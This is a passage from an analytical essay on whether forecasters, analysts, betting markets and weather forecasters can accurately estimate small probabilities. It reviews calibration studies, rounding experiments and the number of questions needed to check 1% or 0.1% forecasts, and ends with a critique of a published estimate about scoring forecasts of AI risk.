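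The supplement also gives an average Brier score of 0.33 for people who answered a question only with 0% or 100%. The project's version of the score adds the errors for both outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. A forecast of 0% or 100% scores either 0 or 2, so an average of 0.33 implies that about one answer in six was wrong, which matches the 16% error rate in the three-year data. People who forecast a question more than once and gave only 0% or 100% averaged 0.19, or about one wrong answer in ten.

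Superforecasters did much better on the forecasts they were certain about than on their others, which suggests that they chose carefully when to be certain. But extreme forecasts tended to come near a question's closing date, when they required less foresight. Good Brier scores also cannot show that superforecasters can tell 1% from 0.1%.

### Intelligence analysts and officials

Studies of intelligence analysts have found them both too cautious and far too confident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports, and two outside experts later judged the outcomes. The forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases.

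The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they thought unlikely happened even less often than they forecast, and events they thought likely happened more often. To correct this, Mandel and Barnes raised the odds of every forecast to the same power, and found that a power of 2.2 made the forecasts match the outcomes best. This turns a forecast of 25% into 8% and a forecast of 10% into 0.8%. A simpler correction, which used only the numbers on the analysts' own scale, changed every 10% to 0%.

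That result suggests that events the analysts rated at 10% happened much less often than one time in ten. But Mandel and Barnes chose the power to fit all the forecasts, including those in the middle of the scale, and tested it on the same data, so the 0.8% is a rough guide and not a measured frequency. The simpler correction would also be risky to use, because a single event that happened after a forecast of 0% would make the log loss infinite.

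The scale may have caused some of the underconfidence. Analysts could choose only 0%, 10%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 75%, 90% or 100%. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. An analyst who believed the chance was 2% had to write either 10%, which was too high, or 0%, which meant war was impossible. The smallest nonzero probability these data can test is therefore 10%.

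Errors in judging outcomes would also have limited the value of a finer scale. The two experts who judged the outcomes agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that they both checked, and Mandel and Barnes left out roughly a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous. If judges get even 2% of outcomes wrong, researchers can't tell from their verdicts whether events happened 1% or 2% of the time. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

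Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. While attending advanced military colleges, the officials estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spent more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Friedman compared them with the Good Judgment Project's forecasters and with 775 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as one group of officials.

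| Stated chance | True or happened: project forecasters | True: officials | True: online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| 95% | 85% | 62% | 55% |

Statements that the officials gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time. They answered 0% or 100% in 6,835 cases and were wrong in more than a quarter of them. Some officials answered in words instead. Statements they said had a "remote chance" of being true were true 12% of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

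In these figures, the officials were wrong more often when they accepted a statement than when they dismissed one. Friedman tested this by giving half of the participants a statement and the other half its opposite, such as whether the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or the other way around. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. The officials seem to have found it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than reasons why it might be false. That tendency would raise estimates for rare disasters, even though overconfidence leads people to set their estimates too low when they confidently dismiss a possibility.

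The analysts each wrote about a familiar region, discussed their drafts with colleagues and had to defend them to a manager, whereas the officials answered dozens of survey questions in one sitting. Mandel and Barnes think that having to answer to skeptical readers made the analysts cautious, and they found more underconfidence on important questions than on unimportant ones. Easy questions cannot fully explain the underconfidence, because the analysts were also more underconfident on hard questions than on easy ones.

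The survey is also a poor model of rare events. Nearly all of its questions were about facts the officials could have looked up. Only 2,546 answers were forecasts, though the officials were even more overconfident on those. Surveyors also tend to pick statements that could plausibly be true. If many of the statements that sound false are true, a person who often answers 5% will do badly, but the same person could do well on a list of possible coups. The survey allowed answers down to 0%, but it is better evidence about people who claim certainty than about the accuracy of a 1% forecast of a war.

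One smaller study did look at a rare event, nuclear proliferation. According to Friedman, Nicholas Miller analyzed 199 judgments about it from US National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint reports. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

### Longshots in betting markets

Gambling provides much more data on small probabilities. Bets on unlikely outcomes tend to lose more money than bets on likely ones, a pattern economists call the favorite–longshot bias. Researchers first noticed it in racetrack betting. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reports that Mukhtar Ali studied more than 20,000 horse races and found that bettors overestimated low chances of winning and underestimated high ones.

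In 2010, Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers published an analysis of 6.4 million starts in American horse races. Betting the same amount on every horse would have lost about 23%, mostly because the track keeps a share of the money. Betting only on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer would have lost about 61%. At exactly 100 to 1, a 61% loss means the horse wins about once in 260 races, while a 23% loss would mean it wins about once in 130. Bettors therefore treated a chance of about 0.4% as if it were about 0.8%.

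Snowberg and Wolfers tested whether bettors on horse races favor longshots because they enjoy the risk or because they misjudge the chances. Either could explain the prices of simple bets on a winner, but misjudgment better predicted the prices of more complicated bets, such as naming the first two horses in order. This is some of the strongest evidence that people overestimate small probabilities when they have money at stake.

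Prediction markets sell contracts on news, politics and sport that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so many people read a price of 5 cents as a 5% chance. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examines 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025 on Kalshi, a federally licensed US prediction market, using each contract's final price and any available daily prices from the previous ten days. Prices generally predicted outcomes well and became more accurate as closing time approached, but people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average.

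The researchers also fitted a straight line to prices and outcomes. According to that line, contracts at 10 cents won 8.6% of the time and contracts at 5 cents won 3.4% of the time. Buyers would therefore have lost 14% and 31% before fees, so the cheapest contracts must have done far worse to bring the average loss above 60%. The line cannot be used to estimate how much worse, because it gives a negative chance of winning for any contract below 1.7 cents.

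Kalshi's prices in this period were whole numbers of cents from 1 to 99. A contract on a one-in-a-million event could not trade below 1 cent, which is 10,000 times its fair price. The Kalshi data cannot test forecasts below about 1%, because a 1-cent price could reflect any probability from 1% down to nearly zero.

Polymarket, Kalshi's larger rival, has more data but a less clear result. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They examined purchases below 10 cents in three ways, as if each buyer had held the contract until it resolved.

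| How the purchases count | Return on purchases below 10 cents | Average gap between outcomes and prices |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −0.23 points |
| Every contract market counts equally | −6.3% | +0.24 points |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.20 points |

An event such as the 2024 presidential election can have a separate market for each candidate, so counting by market gives more weight to events with many markets. Longshots had worse returns in those events and in the events that attracted the most money. With each event counted once, longshot buyers made a profit.

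The average return and the average price error can have opposite signs. Suppose contracts at 1 cent never pay and contracts at 9 cents pay 12% of the time. The payout rates differ from the prices by −1 and +3 percentage points, an average of +1, but the returns are −100% and +33%, an average of −33%. Small price errors near zero produce large percentage losses, so large reported losses on longshots may come from prices that are wrong by a fraction of a percentage point.

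The average contract in this group cost about 1.2 cents, which is the first row's price error divided by its return. It paid off just under 1% of the time, with an uncertainty range of about 0.6% to 1.3%. The market was therefore roughly right about events with a chance near 1%, at least on average across its heavily traded contracts. The range is wide despite 588 million trades because so much of the money went into a limited number of events.

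The results also differed by subject. Across all the money bet, buyers of longshots lost 46% in politics and 13% in cryptocurrency markets. In sports they gained 18%, but the uncertainty range runs from a 75% loss to a 111% gain. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average across all subjects.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found similar differences by subject in 353 million trades on both platforms up to the end of 2025. Le fitted a straight line in log-odds between prices and outcomes. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. Political contracts on Kalshi had a slope of 1.83 between a week and a month before closing, and weather contracts had a slope of 0.73 between three and six hours before closing. If the slope were the only distortion, a price of 5 cents would mean a chance of about 0.5% for the political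 event and about 10% for the weather event.

This calculation illustrates how much the meaning of a price can vary, but it is not a measured result for 5-cent contracts. It leaves out the general tilt toward yes or no that Le's analysis allows for. That analysis used only prices from 5 to 95 cents, so it cannot test forecasts below 5%.

### Why prices near zero mislead

Trading fees are one reason a market price can differ from the true chance even if nobody in the market misjudges the probability. Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer 7% of P(1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. The fee on 100 contracts is 34 cents at a price of either 5 or 95 cents, but that is 6.8% of the $5 stake on the longshot and only 0.4% of the $95 stake on the favorite.

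Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts with a model in which the price equals the true probability when there are no fees. Equal trading fees on both sides keep the price equal to the true probability, but fees on winnings generally do not. Fees cannot explain most of longshot buyers' losses on Kalshi, because the fee is about 7% and the loss is more than 60%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshot buyers on Polymarket also lost money in markets without reported fees.

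Prices for unlikely events can also be too high because traders must wait for their money. Suppose everyone knows that an event will not happen by the end of next year. A trader who buys the "no" side must wait a year to receive $1. If a savings account pays 4%, the trader should pay no more than 96 cents, which leaves the "yes" side at 4 cents for an impossible event. Platforms can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' stakes. In Le's data, prices were compressed more toward 50% when contracts had more than a month to run. Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the last ten days, when interest at 4% would amount to about a tenth of a cent, so waiting cannot explain their result.

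Traders also have little to gain from correcting a price near zero. If a contract at 3 cents has a true chance of 1%, a trader can buy 1,000 "no" contracts for $970 and expect to make about $20 before fees, but has a 1% chance of losing the whole $970. In a market with few traders, nobody may make that trade, and one careless buyer can set the price. This explanation is also incomplete, because Bürgi and colleagues found nearly as much bias in the busiest fifth of Kalshi's markets as in most of the others.

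Even in a busy market without fees, the price need not match traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2006 with a model in which traders care only about expected profit and stake all their money. For each "yes" contract bought at 5 cents, someone else buys the "no" side at 95 cents, so 5% of the money is on "yes". The "yes" buyers could believe the chance is anywhere from 5% to 100%, and the "no" buyers could believe it is anywhere from 0% to 5%. The average belief, weighted by money, could therefore be anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%. At a price of 1 cent, it could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.99%. In other models with more cautious traders, the average belief matches the price, so the size of the gap depends on how people bet.

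Bürgi and colleagues reproduced Kalshi's pattern with a model that combines modest disagreement among traders with a small tendency to overestimate low probabilities. The model is consistent with the horse-racing evidence, though it does not prove that traders overestimate. It also suggests that market prices below about 5 cents are usually better read as upper limits on the probability than as estimates of it, except on subjects where longshots have done well.

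Two popular platforms avoid some of these distortions. Metaculus asks people for probabilities and rewards them with points, so they pay no trading fees and don't have to tie up money. Manifold runs markets in play money, which makes fees and interest less important, although traders still have to decide whether a tiny gain is worth their stake. Both publish calibration charts, but a chart that groups all forecasts below 5% together would not show whether people can tell 1% from 0.1%.

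### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of good calibration. American forecasters began giving the public a percentage chance of rain in the 1960s, and Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in 1977 that these percentages closely matched how often it rained. Moore and colleagues compare the Good Judgment Project's calibration to that of these meteorologists, though the two are least alike near 100%, where the project's forecasters did worst.

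Tornadoes are rare enough to test how well forecasters use small probabilities, whereas rain is usually too common. The Storm Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, publishes daily maps of the chance that a tornado will occur within 25 miles of any point. The lowest categories are 2% and 5%, and the highest is 60%. Places with a chance below 2% get no number.

A single tornado forecast map contains many cases. A circle with a radius of 25 miles covers about 2,000 square miles, so a 2% area the size of Colorado has room for about 50 such circles. If the forecast is right, one of them on average should have a tornado. After 100 similar days, the forecasters would have 5,000 cases, of which about 100 should have had a tornado. If the true chance were 1%, only about 50 would have. One storm system can produce a dozen tornadoes in an afternoon, so the cases are not independent,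 but this is still a far better test than any available for geopolitical forecasts.

In 2018, Gregory Herman, Erik Nielsen and Russ Schumacher checked eight years of these maps. They measured skill as improvement over a forecast based on historical frequencies, and found higher skill for damaging winds than for tornadoes. Accurate 2% forecasts can still have a low skill score. If the usual chance of a tornado is 0.5% and a forecaster correctly raises it to 2%, the expected Brier score improves by only about 1%.

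Tornado forecasters have advantages that other forecasters lack. They start from computer models of the atmosphere that show where conditions favor a storm. They make the same kind of forecast every day and usually know the outcome by the next morning. They can compare thousands of past forecasts with what happened and learn whether tornadoes are more or less common than forecast in areas they gave a 2% chance.

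The average Good Judgment Project forecaster answered 65 questions on unrelated subjects. If each event had a 2% chance, only one or two would be expected to happen, too few for the forecaster to learn whether 2% was right. Many analysts never find out how accurate they were, because intelligence agencies seldom score their forecasts. The weather record therefore shows what people can do near 2% with good models and constant feedback, but not whether the same people could forecast a coup at 2%. It also provides no evidence that anyone can judge a tornado risk of 0.1%, because the lowest probability on the maps is well above that.

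## Do fine distinctions between small probabilities carry information?

A forecaster might give one event a 2% chance and another 5%. One way to test whether the difference reflects knowledge, which a calibration chart does not show, is to replace both numbers with the same number and score the forecasts again. The scores should get worse if the difference reflected knowledge, but if it was guesswork they should not get worse and may improve.

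The answer matters to intelligence agencies because they usually express probabilities in words. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Defenders of such wording argue that world politics is too complex for exact numbers to mean much.

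### The rounding study

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested that argument on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The 1,832 forecasters, each of whom had made at least 25 forecasts in a year, answered 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed.

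The researchers divided the probability scale into bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They compared the Brier scores before and after rounding. Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers averaged each group's scores on a question and counted the question as a single observation. If a group's average score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, the loss from rounding was 25%.

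The bins matched how agencies express uncertainty. A phrase like "we assess" conveys only that something is probably true, which amounts to two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence amount to three bins. An older official scale had seven verbal categories of equal width. The 2015 version has seven of unequal width, including "remote" (up to 5%), "very unlikely" (5% to 20%) and "almost certain" (95% and above).

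| Rounded to | All forecasters: mean loss (median) | Superforecasters: mean loss (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven official categories, 2015 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three equal bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two equal bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Coarse scales made everyone less accurate, superforecasters by far the most. Untrained people who worked alone lost only 0.5% in accuracy on average with either version of the seven categories, so seven words worked almost as well for them as the 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100%.

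The researchers also looked for the smallest number of equal bins at which rounding did no detectable harm. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide, so the lowest would run from 0% to about 9%. That figure is a minimum, because more forecasts per person would give the test more power to detect small losses. Superforecasters' errors probably vary smoothly, so the figure doesn't mean that they think in eleven categories. Once the researchers controlled for accuracy, numeracy and education did not help predict how many bins a person needed.

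### The lowest and highest bins

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the seven equal bins to see where on the scale the losses arose. Forecasts near 0% and near 100% mirror each other, so the two ends have identical results.

| Original forecast | All forecasters: mean loss (median) | Superforecasters: mean loss (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% (−0.5%) | 85.8% (32.2%) |
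| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% (3.7%) | 16.2% (12.1%) |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% (2.2%) | 7.0% (4.1%) |
| 43–56% | 1.3% (1.1%) | 1.8% (1.0%) |

For forecasters as a whole, the lowest and highest bins were the only ones where rounding improved the score on the typical question (hence the negative median). Under the log score, rounding in these bins improved the median by 7.5% and the mean by 1.1%. Most forecasters were therefore too confident in these bins, and rounding a 1% forecast up to 7% protected them from large penalties when they were wrong. Superforecasters lost more from rounding in these bins than in any others under either scoring rule, although their mean loss on the log score was not statistically significant.

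The large percentages for superforecasters exaggerate how much information they lost to rounding. Suppose someone gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, for a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7.1%, the middle of the lowest bin, raises the score by almost 1,200%, to 0.0051. If the event does happen, rounding improves the score by only 10%, from 0.960 to 0.862.

An average of such percentages can make rounding look harmful even when it corrects a mistake. If the true chance was 7.1%, rounding 2% up to 7.1% would improve the expected Brier score from 0.069 to 0.066, but the average percentage change would be a loss of about 1,090%. The median would mislead in the same way, because most unlikely events don't happen. Averaging many people's scores on each question reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

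An earlier version of the study, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), covered 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions. It compared the Brier scores themselves as well as the percentage changes, and the superforecasters' losses still appeared: rounding their forecasts into seven equal bins made them significantly less accurate across the whole scale.

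Part of the loss from rounding comes from shifting the average forecast, not from erasing fine distinctions. If a forecaster gives 1% to every event in the lowest bin, and each event does have a 1% chance of happening, rounding the forecasts to 7.1%, the middle of the bin, raises the expected Brier score from 0.0099 to 0.0137. Rounding them to their own average would leave the score unchanged. Friedman and colleagues tried a version of this and report that their findings held up, though in the 2015 draft it reduced the losses for most groups.

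### Does the result depend on extreme forecasts?

The 2018 article states that its findings do not depend on extreme probability estimates. Jeffrey Friedman had earlier seemed to suggest otherwise to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, a rare kind of event. He told the project that forecasters achieved "their highest returns to precision when describing very small probabilities" and could reliably distinguish between probabilities such as 5% and 2%. The project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* discusses a conference paper on the same research.

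The two statements are compatible if precision helps everywhere but helps most at the ends of the probability scale. The article found this pattern for superforecasters, who lost accuracy in all seven bins. For forecasters in general, the 2015 draft showed a mean loss of 31.9% in the lowest bin, much more than in any other, while the article shows 3.4%, so Friedman's remark fits the early results better than the final ones.

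Precision also mattered most for easy questions. The draft looked separately at forecasts of 5% or less made within two weeks of a question's closing date. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts into seven equal bins raised their Brier scores on these by an average of 6,512%, compared with 10.3% on forecasts made at least 83 days ahead. With the official 2015 categories, the loss on the long-range forecasts was only 1.3%. The article is right that a loss remained after excluding the easy forecasts, but exact numbers helped less when forecasts were made further ahead. Most warnings about rare disasters concern periods much longer than 83 days.

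### Distinctions below 5%

The lowest of the seven equal bins includes both 1% and 14%, so a loss there could come entirely from treating 1% and 10% as the same. Testing Friedman's example of 5% and 2% requires a narrower bin. The 2015 draft includes one, the official "remote" category, which covers only forecasts up to 5%. Rounding all of these forecasts to the middle of the category improved the scores of forecasters as a whole by 2.2% on average and by 3.6% on the typical question. It worsened superforecasters' scores by 27.2% on average but by only 0.4% on the typical question. None of these four changes was statistically significant.

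At the other end of the scale, moving superforecasters' forecasts of 95% or more to the middle of their category improved scores by an average of 39%. Confident forecasts that an event would happen therefore seem to have been less reliable than confident forecasts that it wouldn't.

In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) similarly report that rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate. They report no significant loss of accuracy from rounding to the nearest 5%, which turns 2% into 0% and 3% into 5%.

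Finding no significant loss is only weak evidence that these distinctions are worthless. If an event's true chance is 1%, raising the forecast from 1% to 2.5% adds only 0.000225 to the expected Brier score, about 1/400 of superforecasters' average score of 0.093, so the tests could easily miss an ability to separate 1% from 3%.

The data cannot show that people can distinguish 1% from 0.1%, because participants answered in whole percentages. Of all forecasts, 49% were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. About 19% were exactly 0% or 100%. Before computing log scores, the researchers changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% to avoid infinite penalties, so forecasts of 0% and 1% received the same log score.

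According to Mellers and colleagues, the average forecaster used 22 different values in the second year of the tournament and 30 in each of the next two. Using only multiples of five would allow 21. According to the 2015 draft, forecasters were especially willing to give exact numbers close to zero. But giving one event 1% and another 3% doesn't show that a forecaster knows which is more likely.

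Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*) found in experiments that asking national security professionals to put numbers on their judgments increased overconfidence, mainly among the least accurate. This fits the finding that rounding helped typical forecasters near 0% and 100%. The superforecasters' results may therefore not apply to ordinary analysts.

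### Measuring precision in log-odds

Equal bins are poorly suited to studying the tails because they are much wider there on the log-odds scale. The middle one of seven equal bins runs from 43% to 57%, which is 0.25 units of base-10 log-odds. The lowest runs from 0% to 14%, which makes it infinitely wide. Even if it started at 1%, it would be 1.2 units wide, almost five times as wide as the middle one, and if it started at 0.1%, it would be 2.2 units wide. Rounding therefore erases much larger differences in evidence near the ends than in the middle, which helps explain why superforecasters lost the most from rounding there. The 2015 official categories reduce the problem with narrower bins at the ends, but the lowest still groups 0.1% with 5%, although their odds differ about fiftyfold.

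Rounding in log-odds would make the bins equal in this sense, but with few forecasts, the score can improve or worsen by luck as the bins get wider. For example, the score improves if rounding moves a forecast from 75% to 77% and the event happens. Very wide bins turn every forecast into 50%, which gives all forecasters the same score and improves the scores of those who were worse than chance.

A proposal from the online forecasting community replaces rounding with random noise. The method has four steps:

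1. Convert each forecast to log-odds.
2. Add a random number from a range centered on zero, then convert back to a probability.
3. Score the altered forecasts with the log score and average the result over many repetitions.
4. Widen the range until the score is noticeably worse, which the proposal takes to mean an increase of 0.01 in the average log loss.

More precise forecasts reach that point with less noise. The Good Judgment Project's survey forecasts reached it with noise that multiplied or divided the odds by up to about 2.1. The factor was about 1.9 for the project's prediction markets and for PredictionBook, a website where people record their own predictions, and about 1.8 for Metaculus.

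On this measure, a typical forecast of 20% in the project's surveys could be shifted at random to anywhere between about 11% and 35% before the overall score got noticeably worse. The factor behind this range is an average over all the forecasts, and those near zero have very little effect on it, so it doesn't show that forecasters can tell 1% from 2%.

If noise multiplies or divides the odds of correct 50% forecasts by up to about 1.6, the forecasts spread from 38% to 62% and the log loss rises by 0.01. For correct 1% forecasts, the same rise in log loss requires a factor of up to about nine, which spreads them from about 0.1% to 8%. A set of forecasts with many small probabilities will therefore seem less precise than a set of forecasts near 50%, even if its forecasters are just as skilled. That could account for some of the differences between the platforms.

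According to a comment on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, the site at the time accepted only whole percentages up to 99%, so no scoring method could detect finer distinctions in the tail of its forecasts.

The proposed threshold would be too coarse even with unlimited decimal places. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 1% to half of a set of events and 0.1% to the other half. Replacing every forecast with the average, 0.55%, would erase a tenfold distinction but raise the average log loss by only about 0.002. That is a fifth of the amount that counts as noticeable, so the method would treat the distinction as noise.

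## How many forecasts would it take to check a 1% or a 0.1% estimate?

A 1% forecast is hard to check because the event usually won't happen whether its true probability is 1% or 0.1%. Telling the two apart takes hundreds of independent questions, and dividing both probabilities by ten multiplies that number by about ten.

### Counting events

If an event has a chance p on each of n independent questions, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance and 100 questions, this is 37%, so 100 questions without an event are weak evidence against 1%. With 299 questions, it falls just below 5%, the level at which researchers conventionally reject a hypothesis. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. After n questions without an event, the highest chance still compatible with the record is about 3/n.

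| Chance to rule out | Questions needed, all without an event | Questions needed to tell it from a chance ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 125 |
| 1% | 299 | about 630 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 6,300 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 6.3 million |

The last column is larger because a fair test must also work when the smaller figure is correct. If the true chance is 0.1%, 299 questions will still produce at least one event 26% of the time, and the researcher will fail to rule out 1%. With 630 questions, the researcher can conclude that the chance is 1% after three or more events and 0.1% after two or fewer. If the true chance is 1%, about six events are expected, and the researcher will choose wrongly 5% of the time. If it is 0.1%, the researcher will choose wrongly 3% of the time. Finer distinctions take many more questions, with about 1,600 needed to tell 1%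 from 2% at the same error rates.

The Good Judgment Project asked about 115 questions a year in its first three years. If every question had been about an independent rare event, the project would have needed five and a half years to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and about 26,000 years to rule out a one-in-a-million chance.

Engineers face the same problem with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, 300 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers.

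The rule gives an upper limit, which people can mistake for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, regulators want companies to use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. The guide warns that this can make a side effect seem more common than it is. If nobody in a trial of 300 patients had the side effect, the rule gives 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million.

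### Linked events

These numbers apply only if the events are independent. Many rare events share causes, so a long record without any such events may reflect one stretch of good luck.

Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, calculated this effect for banks whose borrowers had never defaulted. With 300 independent borrowers and no defaults, the upper limit on the yearly chance of default is 0.99%. They then assumed that each borrower's chance of default depends partly on the state of the economy, using the lowest correlation in the international capital rules for corporate loans (12%). The limit rose to 2.78%, the same as for about 106 independent borrowers. With 700 correlated borrowers, the limit was 1.45%, the same as for about 205 independent ones. Adding 400 borrowers was therefore equivalent to adding only about 100 independent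 ones, because all the borrowers faced the same economic conditions that year.

Political forecasts have the same weakness. A hundred questions about coups in a hundred countries during one calm year provide less evidence than a hundred questions spread over decades. Collecting more forecasts on the same question doesn't help, so the Good Judgment Project's first three years provide at most 344 tests of whether events happen as often as forecasters expect, one for each question.

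### Comparing two forecasters

Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% on every question and another gives 1%. On each question without an event, the first forecaster's log loss is 0.009 lower than the second's, and on each question with an event it is 2.3 higher, so one event cancels the advantage from about 254 questions without one. After 630 questions, the comparison depends only on the number of events. The 1% forecaster has the better log score if there were three or more, which is the same rule as before, and the better Brier score if there were four or more. If the true chance is 1%, the 0.1% forecaster would still have the better Brier score about 13% of the time.

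Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a more general version of this for forecasts of quantities such as losses on shares. When two forecasters each state a range that should contain the result 99% of the time, the difference between their scores is known in advance except on days when the result falls outside either range, so only those days count towards the effective sample. Ten thousand forecasts at the 99% level contain little more than a hundred such days, and no statistical test can work without them.

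The Diebold–Mariano test, widely used to compare forecasters, is unreliable when events are scarce. It divides the average difference in scores by an estimate of how much the difference varies. If no event has happened, the less cautious forecaster, who gave the event a lower probability, has scored slightly better every time. Because the difference has hardly varied, the test result strongly favors that forecaster. If the true chance is 1%, no event happens in 37% of sets of 100 questions, and the test then favors a forecaster who said 0.1% over one who correctly said 1%. Coelho examined this problem on seven stock indices, using 250-day periods and forecasts at the 97.5% level. Of the significant results in favor of the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those in favor of the more cautious one.

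Comparing forecasters takes many questions even when the events aren't rare. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a Metaculus employee simulated a perfect forecaster and several who made random errors in log-odds, on questions whose true probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 50 questions, a forecaster whose odds were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6 beat the perfect forecaster 24% of the time. With 100 questions, a standard test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

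For events with a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster needs about 180 questions to have a 95% chance of a better log score than a forecaster who makes errors. With errors of the same size on events with a 1% chance, the perfect forecaster needs about 4,000 questions.

### A hundred million forecasts, or a thousand?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always states it, while G states 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and F and G answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95%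 chance of outscoring G under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

A footnote in the essay gives the reasoning, with ε as G's lowest forecast (here 0.01):

1. F and G differ on only a fraction ε of the events.
2. On those events, F's expected log score is better by an amount proportional to ε, and the Brier score by an amount proportional to ε².
3. Averaged over all events, the advantages are proportional to ε² and ε³, or about 0.0001 and 0.000001.
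4. The variance of each forecaster's score is about 0.1 per question, so the random error in an average over N questions is about √(0.1/N).
5. For that error to be smaller than F's advantage, N must be around 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

The reasoning is correct as a rough estimate, but the huge numbers come mostly from assuming that F and G answer different questions. Their total scores then depend heavily on which of them happened to get the surprising elections and close matches. In a tournament, forecasters usually answer the same questions. F and G would give identical forecasts and get identical scores whenever the true chance was 1% or more, so only the questions with a true chance below 1% would affect the comparison.

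The table compares the published figures with a new calculation, which is not from the essay. The new calculation keeps the requirement that F have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

| Design | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, published estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, new calculation | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Same questions, chances spread from 0% to 100% | about 140,000 | about 100,000 |
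| Same questions, all with chances below 1% | about 1,400 | about 1,000 |

The second row is higher than the first because the published estimate leaves out constant factors. The fourth row is lower by a factor of more than a million. Its design has 1,400 questions with an average chance of 0.5%, so about seven events should happen. F's log loss is lower by an average of 0.005 on each question without an event, or about 7 in total, and higher by an average of 0.5 on each event, or about 3.5 in total. F therefore finishes ahead unless unusually many events happen or they happen on questions where F gave the lowest forecasts.

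The number of questions needed in this design grows in proportion to 1/ε. If G's lowest forecast were 0.01% instead of 1%, about 100,000 to 140,000 questions with chances below 0.01% would be enough, whereas the essay's formula gives 10 quadrillion for the log score.

Larger errors are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a forecaster A who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and a forecaster B who puts it at one in a million. Suppose A and B gave these same probabilities on 300 independent questions whose outcomes became known. If no event happened, that would be enough to reject A's forecasts at the 5% level. If even one happened, it would be strong evidence against B, whose forecasts implied only a 0.03% chance of any event.

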